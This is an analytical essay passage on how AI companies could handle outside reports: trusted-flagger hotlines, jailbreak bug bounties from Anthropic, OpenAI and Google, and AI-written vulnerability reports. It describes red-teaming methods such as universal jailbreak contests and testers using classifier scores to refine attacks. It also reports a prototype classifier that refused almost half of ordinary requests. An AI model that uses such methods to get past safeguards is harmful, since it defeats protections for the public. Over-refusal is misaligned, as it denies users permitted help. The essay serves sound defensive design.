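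Relying on the record has two further problems. It is an average across different kinds of report, and a hotline that is excellent at spotting coded requests for child abuse material may be much worse at judging manipulated pictures of adults. The record also becomes outdated, because the hotline earned it while staff were checking every report, and once they stop, nobody is measuring its accuracy. If Tarnbrook does block first, it still has to do the full review later.

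No reporter's accuracy record seems good enough to justify training on its reports without checking them first. Skipping the check saves very little time, because even a quick adjustment to one of Anthropic's classifiers often takes 1 to 10 days. But if the rights-holder group is right 99% of the time, 9 of its 900 monthly reports are wrong, and a method like Rapid Response could turn those 9 into about 9,000 bad training examples. Even an accurate report may be a poor training example if the classifier has already seen hundreds like it.

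YouTube has offered a similar privilege for years. Anyone can ask it to remove a video through a public copyright form, and each request affects one video or a handful. A few thousand approved rights holders can also use Content ID, a system that compares their reference files with uploaded videos and automatically claims the matches. Google, which owns YouTube, treats a history of complete and valid removal requests as the main sign that an applicant needs stronger tools and understands copyright, so a good record helps an applicant earn access, as it might for a hotline.

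Even so, one bad reference file can affect thousands of videos. Google's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* gives the example of a news channel that uploaded public domain footage of a Mars rover. The channel ended up making claims against other broadcasters who had used the same footage, and against NASA, which had shot it. This can happen without anyone lying. When Google removes a bad reference file, it can at least release every claim that came from it. A classifier has no record of which decisions came from which example, so Tarnbrook would probably have to retrain it.

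An automated system with a small error rate can still make millions of errors. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports that uploaders disputed only 0.51% of that year's claims. They won 67% of those disputes, or about 8.7 million. Some of these were probably sound claims that the rights holder didn't defend in time, and some wrong claims must have gone undisputed, so the true number of errors could be higher or lower.

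### What OpenAI offers trusted flaggers

According to OpenAI's *The UK Online Safety Act*, a page last updated on 29 July 2026, trusted flaggers are organisations that work with the company by agreement or because the law requires it. OpenAI reviews their reports against its terms and policies, "just like all other reports". Trusted flaggers use the same web forms as the public but write from their organisation's email address.

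This rules out a lower standard of proof, at least on paper. OpenAI aims to complete reviews of reports within 10 business days, with no shorter target for trusted flaggers, and follows up only if it needs more information or has something to add. It may well review trusted flaggers' messages first, but it doesn't commit to that here, and without that priority the status only makes their email address recognisable. OpenAI also doesn't say on this page whether it uses any reports to train its classifiers.

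The ordinary reporting form did badly in a small test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. For *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, CCDH researchers set up a ChatGPT account in September 2025 for an invented 13-year-old girl in Dublin. They held one conversation about self-harm and suicide and another about eating disorders, sometimes adding "This is for a presentation" when ChatGPT didn't readily answer. The answers included fictional suicide notes and instructions for very low-calorie diets.

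The next day they reported the 20 worst answers one by one through OpenAI's form for EU users, then watched Mimi's inbox for two weeks. The only reply came after seven days. It didn't identify which of the 20 reports it was about or address the chatbot's behaviour.

The result matters because a child who reports a dangerous answer and hears nothing has good reason to stop reporting. But all 20 reports came from one account on one day and covered only two conversations. Even if the reports had been independent, one reply would be compatible with a true reply rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%. They weren't independent, and OpenAI could have handled them together and answered once. If the 10-day target already applied in 2025, the researchers also stopped watching for replies at about the deadline.

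More importantly, CCDH counted only replies. OpenAI could have read all 20 reports and changed something but replied about only one, or it could have read none. No one sent the same 20 answers from a trusted flagger's address, so there is no comparison to show whether priority makes a difference.

### The removal rates of two French flaggers

The best source of numbers on priority reporters is the annual reports that the DSA requires from trusted flaggers. These reports concern posts and images on online services, so any lesson for classifiers is by analogy.

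Point de Contact is a French association that works against online abuse. The French regulator, Arcom, made it a trusted flagger on 27 March 2025. Point de Contact received 122,317 reports that year, according to its *Rapport de Transparence 2025* (2026). Its four lawyers processed 79,691 of them and judged 45,825 items illegal. They sent 29,640 notices to online services. They passed some of the other cases to partner hotlines abroad, and some items were already offline. Of the items in the notices, 28,800 (97%) are no longer online.

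Most of that figure comes from a single company, the French hosting firm OVHcloud. Child abuse networks were using an image-hosting site on its servers, and OVHcloud received nine in ten of Point de Contact's notices.

| Where the notices went | Notices | Removed | Removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OVHcloud | 26,543 | 26,543 | 100% |
| Other hosting and internet access providers | 2,382 | 1,798 | 75% |
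| Very large online platforms | 571 | 332 | 58% |
| Other online platforms | 144 | 127 | 88% |

Without OVHcloud, the rate is 73%. Hosting firms have no duty to give trusted flaggers priority, because Article 22 covers only online platforms. Only 715 of the 29,640 notices went to services with that duty, so we can learn almost nothing from the 97% rate about what priority achieves. Those services removed 459 of the items, or 64%, but they received a different and more contentious mix of notices, so their lower rate doesn't show that priority backfires.

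The removal rate also depends heavily on the type of content. Services removed 99.88% of the material that Point de Contact reported under child protection. INHOPE's *Point de Contact Publishes 2025 Transparency Report* (2026) gives a rate of 64% for intimate images shared without consent. This matches the rate for Point de Contact's whole category of sexual violence (977 of 1,532), which also includes sexual blackmail and harassment. The very large platforms removed only half of the reported hate speech and other illegal speech.

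In its press release, Point de Contact (2026) explains that services often don't regard intimate images of adults as "manifestly" illegal, and so take longer over them. A moderator can see that a picture is sexual but not whether the person in it agreed to its publication. So a low rate here may have little to do with the quality of the notices.

The second French organisation, e-Enfance, runs 3018, a national helpline for young people facing harassment and online abuse. e-Enfance became France's first trusted flagger in November 2024. According to its *Rapport de transparence 2025* (2026), it had already been flagging content for almost 15 years to a few platforms that agreed to consider its reports. In 2025 it made 4,150 requests to remove content or accounts. Only 1,946 fell under its trusted flagger status, and nearly all the rest concerned private messaging, which Article 22 does not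 cover.

e-Enfance's *Transparency Report 2025*, an English summary, sorts the services' reporting channels into six levels. The table adds the removal rates e-Enfance gives for some of them.

| Level | Reporting channel | Examples | Removal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dedicated portal that recognises trusted flaggers and tracks their notices | Meta, TikTok, Discord, eBay | TikTok 83%, Instagram 55.5%, Discord 45.5% |
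| 2 | Dedicated form or email address, no visible tracking | Snapchat, Google, Telegram, WhatsApp | Telegram 80.6%, Snapchat 43%, YouTube 34.5% |
| 3 | General legal contact point, no guarantee of priority | Shein | Not given |
| 4 | General form or email address that mentions trusted flaggers, priority in principle | X, Pinterest, Roblox, Reddit | X 23%, Roblox 0% (of 7 notices) |
| 5 | General form or email address that doesn't mention them | Temu, Twitch, Yubo | Not given |
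| 6 | Missing or broken | Doxbin, Leakimedia | Not given |

OpenAI's arrangement would be at about level 4, though e-Enfance found that platforms at that level guarantee priority in principle, and OpenAI's page contains no such guarantee. Removal rates vary widely within the top two levels, so a good portal doesn't by itself determine how much a platform removes. Telegram removed four-fifths of what e-Enfance reported through a channel without visible tracking, while Discord, which has a proper portal, removed less than half. Some of these rates are based on few notices (36 to Telegram, 44 to Discord), and the notices may have concerned quite different things.

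X answered every one of e-Enfance's 65 notices and removed 15 of the items. By CCDH's measure, it would have had a perfect score.

Arcom accredited both organisations, but they didn't always get the same treatment. Point de Contact lists TikTok among the services where it uses the ordinary notice form, along with 20 of the other 31 services in its table, while e-Enfance puts TikTok in the top level because of TikTok's dedicated portal. A company that wants to treat priority reporters fairly should probably start by giving them all the same reporting channel.

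### Why a removal rate is not accuracy

Reporter precision is the share of a reporter's reports that prove correct on independent review. The 97% for Point de Contact and the 23% for e-Enfance on X are removal rates, so they don't measure how often either organization is right.

The removal rate depends on the judgment of both the sender and the platform, and either can be wrong. A platform may delete lawful posts without looking closely because it trusts the sender, or leave illegal posts up because it is short of moderators or dislikes removing things. Point de Contact reported 13 items on Facebook as hate speech, and Facebook expressly refused to remove five. Either Point de Contact or Facebook was mistaken about those five, but we can't tell which from the removal rate.

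Some removals involve no decision about the notice. Point de Contact counts an item as removed if people in France can no longer reach it, whether or not the service replied. Of the 54 items it reported on Instagram, 45 were gone, but Instagram never confirmed taking action on 12 of those. Users may have deleted some of the 12 themselves. The definition also counts an item that is still visible in Belgium, and e-Enfance complains that some platforms block content only in France instead of deleting it.

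To estimate precision, somebody has to look at the cases again. Suppose a flagger sends 1,000 notices and the platform removes 970 of the items. The platform draws 100 of the 970 at random and gives them to reviewers who don't know who reported them or what happened next. The reviewers find that 10 of the 100 should have stayed up. If the same share holds for all 970, then

970 × 0.90 = 873

so the platform correctly upheld about 873 of the 1,000 notices. The removal rate is 97%, but only about 87% of the notices led to a removal that a blind reviewer would support.

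That figure is still uncertain. With 10 errors in a sample of 100, the true error rate could plausibly be between about 5.5% and 17.4%, so the number of correct removals could be between about 800 and 917. Nobody has reviewed the 30 refusals either. The flagger's precision is (873 + 30) / 1,000, or 90.3%, if it was right about all of them, and 87.3% if it was wrong about all of them. The refusals make little difference in this example, but they would be the largest source of uncertainty for e-Enfance on X, where 50 of 65 items stayed up.

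We would also learn very little about Point de Contact from a plain random sample. OVHcloud accounts for 92% of its removals, so about 92 of 100 sampled cases would be child abuse images from a single website. Only three or four would come from the whole category of sexual violence, where the judgement is hardest. Point de Contact might appear almost perfect even if it were wrong about a fifth of its intimate-image notices. Tarnbrook should therefore sample each type of harm separately and keep a precision figure for each, even if some figures are based on few cases.

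Neither French organisation publishes a blind review of this kind, and neither could conduct one alone because much of the reported content is gone. The 2025 figures are therefore good evidence of what services did with the notices, but the accuracy of the notices is still unknown.

### False copyright claims by type of access

YouTube's copyright figures come closer to measuring accuracy, because Google reports how often its review team judged a claim false. They also let readers compare people with and without privileged access. Besides the public form, YouTube has a Copyright Match Tool, which finds likely copies of a person's videos and lets them request removal, and an Enterprise Webform with limited access.

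The table below shows the results by tool for July to December 2023. "Abuse" here means a likely false claim of ownership that the reviewers thought was deliberate. An "invalid" request typically comes from a misunderstanding or lacks necessary information.

| Tool | Abuse | Invalid requests | Removals that uploaders formally contested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public form | 6.17% | 6.48% | 7.5% |
| Copyright Match Tool | 0.96% | 4.04% | 1.8% |
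| Enterprise Webform | 0.00% | 1.34% | 1.5% |

In 2025, according to TorrentFreak, YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6% of requests through the public form to be likely false claims, again over ten times the rate across the other removal tools. Uploaders contested 9.9% of removals through the public form, up from 7.5%.

Google argues from this that opening a tool to everyone invites abuse. That's plausible. Google describes impersonators who pretend to be celebrities or large companies, and "backdaters" who claim to have made a video before its real creator did. People who have gone through an application and could lose their access are less likely to try this. But the figures don't show that privileged access makes anyone more honest, because Google mostly gives the stronger tools to people who have already behaved well. It would see a lower rate even if the tools had no effect on behaviour.

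The zero should also be treated with some suspicion. It counts only what reviewers caught, and they will catch less if they look less closely at requests from large media companies. Uploaders contested 1.5% of removals requested through the Enterprise Webform, a low rate but well above zero. Uploaders can also be wrong, and YouTube accepted fewer than a quarter of their objections across all three tools.

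The column of invalid requests may be the more useful one for Tarnbrook. Deliberate abuse almost disappears among users of the restricted tools, but honest mistakes don't. In the Copyright Match Tool, 4% of requests were still invalid. A company that screens its priority reporters well should expect most of their remaining errors to be honest, and it can't find those errors by checking for dishonesty.

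### What trusted flaggers told interviewers

The published figures leave out the work behind each notice. Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026), in *There is literally zero funding*, interviewed trusted flaggers about that work. They emailed all 46 organisations on the EU's public list on 30 October 2025 and sent no reminders. Eight people from seven organisations took part, in interviews of about an hour each. The organisations' work ranged from consumer law to online hate.

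Two of the researchers coded the first three transcripts separately, and the whole team then grouped the codes into six themes, covering problems such as obstruction by platforms, lack of resources and uncertainty about what is illegal. They also studied the organisations' websites. Several interviewees had asked to meet other flaggers, so the team held a 90-minute online workshop for seven people from five of the organisations and presented the themes to them. No participant disagreed with any of the themes.

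One organisation spent six or seven months applying for trusted flagger status, and its representative put the work at more than 200 hours, spread over several people. The status brought no money. One interviewee described trusted flagging as "basically just an extra task" on top of everything else, and in another organisation it fell to whoever had time. An interviewee also knew of groups that don't apply because they know they won't be paid, so those groups are missing from every removal rate.

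The platforms' forms slowed the work. Meta accepted only 20 links per report, so one flagger, who used to send a single email, had to split a case into batches, and Meta removed the posts 20 at a time. Another interviewee described a platform that accepted at most 10 links, through a page that expired after an hour. At the workshop, participants compared workarounds, such as pasting extra links into a free-text box, but worried that the platform's records would miss those links.

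This may partly explain why the public record looked wrong to them. Platforms have to explain their moderation decisions, and the EU collects these explanations in a public database. Sekwenz and colleagues showed the interviewees screenshots of its data on trusted flaggers' notices. One thought the database held perhaps fewer than 10 of their organisation's reports, although the organisation had sent tens. Another said, "It does not reflect reality."

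Nobody could say for certain why. Some interviewees suspected that platforms remove illegal posts under their own terms of service and record them that way, which loses the link to the flagger's legal notice. One had sent notices under specific laws, and the platform replied that the content didn't violate its terms. If that happens often, the database undercounts flaggers' work, and any accuracy rate calculated from it for them would be meaningless.

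Even the speed of priority review proved hard to measure. The workshop participants couldn't agree whether to measure it from when they submit a notice or from when the platform acknowledges it. If a platform takes a week to acknowledge a notice and then an hour to act on it, the measured time could be either just over a week or one hour.

Seven of the 46 organisations responded to a single email, which is a respectable rate but a weak basis for general claims, and flaggers with grievances may have been more willing to talk. Sekwenz and colleagues did not interview platforms or regulators, so the study lacks Meta's side. They found no new codes after five interviews, which suggests that they had heard the main complaints of the people they spoke to. Their conclusion that the status makes platforms act faster and more often is weaker, because they measured neither speed nor frequency and some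 interviewees thought that reporting had become slower.

The complaints about forms and records seem more reliable, because they are specific and e-Enfance independently reports similar problems. It says a report takes 60 to 75 minutes on average, partly because evidence requirements differ between platforms and sometimes within the same service. At that rate, its 4,150 removal requests would have taken more than 4,000 hours.

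Tarnbrook can spare its hotline most of these problems with little effort. It can accept a whole case in one upload, immediately confirm when it was received, and give it a number that appears on every later decision. It should also record separately whether a report was correct under its policy, what staff did about it, and whether engineers used it in training. With those records, it could calculate the hotline's precision, which no outsider can do for the French flaggers.

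Funding is more awkward, since money from Tarnbrook could make the hotline less independent. Member platforms supplied 12% of Point de Contact's budget in 2025. One of them was X, which Point de Contact blames for much of the low removal rate on very large platforms. X ended its membership and funding in 2026. Point de Contact gives no reason, and the decision may have had nothing to do with its criticism of X. Point de Contact would like an EU fund for trusted flaggers, financed partly by fines under the DSA. e-Enfance proposes a levy on the largest platforms and search engines. AI companies could set up a common fund without waiting for a law, so that no single company could cut off a hotline's funding.

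## Bug bounties and invited testers

When Tarnbrook's hotline reports a coded request for abuse material, staff act quickly because they trust the hotline's judgement. A bounty hunter who reports a jailbreak doesn't need that trust, because staff run the jailbreak themselves under conditions the company fixed beforehand and pay if it works, whoever sent it.

Bug bounties and invited testing only suit failures that the company's staff can reproduce, so they can't replace hotline staff's knowledge of code words. The company also has to define success precisely enough for outside testers to tell whether they have achieved it, which proved awkward in Anthropic's early programmes.

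### Anthropic's tests in 2024 and 2025

In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in high-risk subjects such as chemical and biological weapons. It worked with HackerOne, which hosts bounties for other organisations. Only invited researchers could take part, and they attacked a classifier system that Anthropic had not yet released. According to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), Anthropic would accept only repeatable flaws that consistently produced a variety of bad outputs.

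Participants received ten forbidden questions and had to find a single jailbreak that got Claude to answer all of them in detail. Anthropic estimates that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking the prototype classifiers over two months, but none of them succeeded.

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack an improved version. This time there were eight questions, all about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on them, over more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four participants passed all eight questions, on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged that one of the four, a team of two people, had a universal jailbreak. A second was a borderline case, because the participant had to change the jailbreak for some questions and feed in parts of the answer for the last. The other two got detailed answers to every question, but their methods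 did not meet the contest's definition of "universal".

Two days into the challenge, Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 for the first participant to pass all eight questions and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Two different participants won these prizes, and Anthropic then gave a combined $25,000 to the other two who passed all eight questions. The $55,000 total comes to about $15 for each hour participants spent attacking the system, and almost all of them earned nothing.

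One participant found a universal jailbreak in the improved version and nobody had found one in the prototype, but these numbers are too small to show that the improved version was weaker. If people find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate per hour of effort, finding none in 3,000 hours is compatible with any rate up to about one per 1,000 hours, because the upper 95% limit with zero successes is roughly 3 divided by the hours spent. One success in 3,700 hours is well within that range.

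The public challenge was also easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it would normally try to patch a weakness.

Claude graded each answer by comparing it with one from a model without safeguards. It refused to grade about 1% of all submissions, and about 10% of those for one question. Anthropic later calculated that 0.26% of all submissions would have been graded differently on a rerun. Even a small error rate could matter a lot to somebody one question short of a prize, so staff regraded two participants who had passed the seventh question and failed the eighth.

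In May 2025, Anthropic raised its top reward to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025). The programme was again open only by invitation, to experienced testers and people who had shown they could find jailbreaks. On 22 May, the participants moved to a successor programme covering Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had noticed on social media or forums. This is closer to flagging than to a bounty, because the reporter is passing on someone else's attack.

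### Anthropic's current terms

The newest programme opened on HackerOne in July 2026 and accepts reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anthropic wants to grade them with its draft severity scale, which gives a technique zero for breadth if it works on only one vulnerability. When it redeployed the model, Anthropic also announced that it was setting up a team to monitor its main jailbreak channels around the clock. Neither announcement mentions a reward, so the programme may be more a reporting channel than a bounty.

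Anthropic also has a public bounty for security flaws in its code and infrastructure. The 7 May 2026 version of the rules excludes jailbreaks, which Anthropic asks people to email instead, with enough detail for staff to reproduce them. Anthropic promises to acknowledge security reports within three business days. Anyone who submits one gives the company full rights to use the data in it to fix flaws, including by sharing details with third parties.

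Under the same rules, Anthropic supports publication in principle, but researchers may not tell anyone that a flaw exists until Anthropic confirms in writing that they can. The rules set no deadline for this confirmation, though they refer researchers to HackerOne's disclosure guidelines. Researchers may still report similar flaws to other companies. Anthropic promises not to sue people who act in good faith, but it alone decides who has done so.

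Legal risk can deter people from testing. The US Department of Justice stopped seeking criminal charges for good-faith security research in 2022, but HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. HackerOne therefore offers a standard promise that companies can adopt, under which they refrain from legal action over authorised work and support researchers if third parties pursue them for it.

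### OpenAI's and Google's terms

OpenAI pays more for a universal jailbreak but lets fewer people look for one. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that got the model to answer ten biological and chemical safety questions, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the top reward but reduced the number of questions to five. The prompt had to work from a clean chat without triggering moderation.

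On 9 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned this into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and the people OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under the announced terms, only GPT-5.6 is in scope from 28 July, and OpenAI will tell participants about later changes.

OpenAI also launched a public bounty for safety problems in March 2026. It pays for reports of problems such as agent hijacking, in which an attacker's text tricks an AI system acting on a user's behalf into doing harm or leaking data (OpenAI, 2026). The hijacking must work at least half the time. Rewards go up to $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Jailbreaks are out of scope.

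Google's October 2025 AI bug bounty also excludes jailbreaks, along with prompt injections (hidden instructions that trick a model). SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google still wants to hear about these problems but doesn't think a bounty is the right way to handle them. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* puts the top reward at $30,000 rather than $20,000, probably because it includes a bonus that SecurityWeek leaves out.

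| Programme | Who can take part | Jailbreaks | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Security researchers | Yes | None announced |
| Anthropic, security | Public | No, send by email | Not in the rules |
| OpenAI, biology | Accepted applicants | Universal ones | $50,000 |
| OpenAI, safety | Public | No | $7,500 |
| Google, AI products | Researchers | No, but reports welcome | $20,000 or $30,000 |

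An uninvited tester who finds a serious jailbreak will often have no way to claim a reward for it. The companies have a reasonable case for this, because engineers can usually finish fixing a software flaw, while people can keep getting rude or mildly improper answers from a chatbot indefinitely. OpenAI may reward findings outside its listed categories, but only if they offer a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Many jailbreaks, including some dangerous ones, would fail the second condition.

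### Government testers and embedded assessors

CAISI and its counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, tested Anthropic's classifiers with far more access than a bounty hunter gets. Anthropic gave them prototypes before launch and models with several levels of protection, from none to full. They also had descriptions of the safeguards, records of known weaknesses, the classifiers' scores and the specific requests the classifiers should block. At critical times they were in touch with Anthropic's staff every day.

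With access to an unprotected model, testers can see what a fully harmful answer looks like and judge whether a jailbreak has produced anything comparable. With access to the classifier's scores, they can see how close they are to getting past it. An ordinary attacker learns only that the classifier blocked a request, while a tester who sees the score fall from 0.95 to 0.80 to 0.65 knows that each change is helping.

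Anthropic used the findings to patch some weaknesses, restructure the safeguard and improve how its classifiers recognise disguised content. The testers' views on what evidence to require and how to monitor a released model also influenced its wider approach. All this is Anthropic's own account, which leaves out how many weaknesses there were and how serious each one was. The results also reflect what a very well-informed attacker could do.

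A company can't give this access to everyone, because leaked documents and scores would help real attackers. Anthropic regards public bounties and expert teams as complementary, because bounties bring many varied reports and expert teams find subtler flaws. After the Fable 5 dispute, it promised to give designated US government partners earlier access to models and safeguards and to assign staff to help them. It also promised to send them the new safeguards it builds after significant jailbreaks, so they can test the repair as well as the original failure.

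In late 2026 both companies went further and let outside assessors work inside them. Anthropic gives six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's, as described in *An update on independent evaluators* (October). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November). The four organizations publish independently within agreed scopes, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

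Some redaction is unavoidable, since nobody should publish a working jailbreak before it is fixed. But the company decides what to remove, and readers can't tell whether a passage was removed because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing. A short public note giving the reason for each redaction would help. If their scope allowed it, embedded assessors could also check decisions that bounty hunters have to take on trust, such as whether someone else had already reported the same jailbreak.

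### Duplicate and split claims

Anthropic's security bounty pays only the first person to submit a report that staff can fully reproduce, and pays once for several flaws with the same cause. The second rule stops people from splitting one discovery into several claims. It is harder to apply to jailbreaks, because there is no faulty line of code to point to. Jailbreaks are also easier to split, because a bounty hunter could have a language model write variants, much as Rapid Response does to produce training data.

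Tarnbrook could settle most cases by experiment. It would train a test version of the classifier on the first jailbreak and its variants, then try the second jailbreak on it. If the test version blocks the second jailbreak, the two claims would share one award. If it doesn't, Tarnbrook has learned something new and would pay again.

A duplicate rule is hard on newcomers, who can't see what others have already reported. Anthropic warns, for example, that it is already working on a broad repair for one kind of flaw in its coding tool, Claude Code, and will probably close new reports of it as duplicates. Regular participants learn from experience which reports are likely to be duplicates. Publishing a list of unrepaired jailbreaks would be reckless, but Tarnbrook could show anyone whose report is rejected as a duplicate the date and a short description of the earlier report. It could also split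 the award between people who independently find the same jailbreak within two weeks. Because the total award would stay the same, nobody would gain by passing a finding to a friend.

Duplicate reports are useful even when they earn no bounty. If three unconnected people find the same jailbreak in a week, attackers can probably find it too. This inference is weaker if all three used the same AI tool. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the software project curl, identifies such shared tool use as a source of duplicates.

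### Findings held back

Suppose a hunter has a prompt that answers four of OpenAI's five questions. Reporting it now might bring a small award, at the company's discretion. Finding the fifth answer would bring $50,000. If the small award is $2,000 (an invented figure), waiting pays whenever the chance of completing the set exceeds

2,000 / 50,000 = 4%

and if the hunter can still claim the small award later, waiting costs almost nothing. Meanwhile the weakness stays open. Rivals provide some pressure, because a programme that pays only the first universal jailbreak punishes people who wait too long.

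Raising rewards can also encourage hunters to delay reports. When OpenAI doubled its reward in July, the increase applied to GPT-5.5, which had 18 days of testing left. Anyone who had held back a working jailbreak since the spring could earn an extra $25,000 by having waited. There's no evidence that anyone did, but hunters may remember the increase when deciding how soon to report their next jailbreak.

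A company can remove most of this incentive by paying for partial results on a published scale and letting the hunter earn the rest of the award later. A hunter could then report four answers, take the partial award and keep looking for the fifth. This requires the company to keep an unrepaired copy of the system for the hunter to attack, much as Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged during the public challenge. If the company raises its rewards, it can also pay the higher amount to everyone who reported in the previous few months.

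The unrepaired copy puts newcomers at a disadvantage, because a company will be reluctant to give strangers long access to a system with a known vulnerability. The company could give them a shorter period of access, or pay them a fixed supplement if staff use their work to complete the jailbreak.

### Machine-written reports

curl is a free program for transferring data, with many billions of installations. Its experience concerns software flaws, but it has published unusually detailed figures on what AI does to a reporting channel. In 2025 the project received many polished, AI-written reports of vulnerabilities that did not exist. The share of reports that its maintainers confirmed fell from over 15% to under 5%, according to the Russian news item *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026).

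curl stopped paying for reports on 1 February 2026 and moved from HackerOne to GitHub. Later that month, Stenberg wrote in *curl security moves again* (2026) that the number of incoming reports had dropped substantially, though he was unsure whether this was because the payments had ended or because the project had changed platforms. GitHub lacked features he wanted, such as a way to publish invalid reports and label them as invalid. curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

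The volume of reports then doubled again, but the share of confirmed vulnerabilities recovered to about 15–16%, according to daily.dev's summary of Stenberg's post *High-Quality Chaos*. By May more than one report a day was arriving, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to Stenberg's figures quoted in *The pressure* (Willison, 2026). The maintainers took no vulnerability reports in July. By October, according to *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026), invented reports had practically disappeared, although every report of the previous few months had involved AI.

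Accurate reports can also overwhelm a team. According to Stenberg's October slides, assessing one report takes hours to days, and better reports take longer. The slides also quote an example from Contrast Security, a security company, of an AI scan that cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000.

curl's latest remedy took effect on 26 October. Reports of low or medium severity now have to go on its public issue tracker, where anyone can help assess them, and only more serious ones stay private. Over 90% of submissions in the last few years were below high severity, according to Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. He isn't worried that people will mistakenly publish a serious flaw as a minor one, because reporters almost never understate a problem.

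Ten days later, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email from Anthropic's automated scanner, a service the project had signed up for. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have introduced the weakness it described.

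Google still pays for reports and still complains about invalid ones. In October 2026, after a surge of automated submissions, it temporarily stopped accepting reports about its own products through its open-source bounty (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*; Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). The contrast with curl fits the idea that payment attracts invalid reports, but AI tools also improved during 2026, and two programmes are too few to separate the causes.

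Jailbreak bounties have an advantage over curl's because a machine can replay a claimed jailbreak and reject it within minutes if it fails, provided the questions and the standard for an answer are fixed. Anthropic's grader did this for thousands of hours of attempts. Tarnbrook's staff would then read only claims that had already worked several times. They would still have to judge severity, so too many genuine but trivial jailbreaks could overwhelm them. Publishing those reports, as curl does, wouldn't help, because attackers could copy the jailbreaks immediately.

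Another option is to limit who can submit reports and how often. Stenberg wants a reporting system with rate limits, a minimum account age and the power to ban abusive users. He expects that curl will eventually need to consider how people have behaved toward other projects. GitHub has split its bounty program into a public and a private scheme after a flood of AI-written reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

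A reputation requirement would exclude newcomers with good findings, whom a bounty is supposed to attract. A submission limit is less restrictive. Tarnbrook could let a new account have one open report at a time and raise the limit with each confirmed finding. A newcomer could then report one real jailbreak immediately but would have to wait to submit more. Someone who wants to send 500 reports could open 500 accounts, so Tarnbrook would also need to verify identities before payment, which excludes some people who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

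### Scope that suits the company

A company can make its product look safer by choosing what to count. OpenAI's bounty for GPT-5.5 covered the model only in the Codex desktop app, so a jailbreak that worked only in ChatGPT was out of scope. In Anthropic's public challenge, four participants got answers to all the questions, and Anthropic credited one of them with a universal jailbreak. Both choices may have been sensible, and Anthropic published its reasoning and paid all four. But when a company announces that nobody found a universal jailbreak, the finding applies only to the definition, product and questions it chose.

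Non-disclosure agreements make this worse if they prevent a hunter from disputing a ruling in public. Discretion over partial awards also favours people the staff already know. Tarnbrook can publish its definition of success before testing starts, keep it fixed until the round ends, and let an outside reviewer decide disputes. It can also publish how many reports it rejected as out of scope and roughly what they were about, so readers can see whether the scope excludes something important.

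Fixed rules are mostly good for newcomers, but a detailed scope takes time to learn, and a beginner is more likely than a regular to spend a month on something that doesn't qualify. Answering questions about scope within a day or two would prevent much of this wasted work.

### Paying for wrongly blocked requests

None of these bounties rewards a participant for showing that a classifier blocks harmless requests. They test for false negatives, so a classifier that blocked everything would pass them all. Anthropic's prototype nearly demonstrated this in 2024, when it withstood 3,000 hours of attack but refused almost half of ordinary traffic. Anthropic discovered the over-refusal by measuring refusals separately.

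A bounty for false positives would have to deal with an oversupply of claims. Finding a universal jailbreak takes great effort, but a hunter could have collected thousands of wrongly blocked requests from that prototype in an afternoon. Tarnbrook should therefore pay for patterns. Suppose a nurse shows that the classifier blocks questions about the maximum safe dose of common medicines. The nurse submits 20 natural wordings, and the classifier blocks 14 of them, or 70%. If one request in 10,000 is of this kind and Tarnbrook handles a million a day, then

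1,000,000 × (1 / 10,000) × 0.70 = 70

people a day are losing an answer they should have had. Tarnbrook could base the reward on that number. This would also discourage the equivalent of what Stenberg calls "crazy combos", strange sequences that AI tools discover and that nobody would use in practice.

Somebody then has to decide whether the blocked requests really are harmless. This is harder than checking a jailbreak, where staff can read the harmful answer. A blocked request has no answer to read, and a question about doses could come from a nurse or from someone planning a poisoning. Tarnbrook could have two pharmacists judge the requests without knowing who sent them, and mix in some harmful requests to check that the pharmacists weren't approving everything. Before loosening the classifier, Tarnbrook would also have to test similar harmful requests, because an attacker could use this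 bounty to try to get harmful requests allowed.

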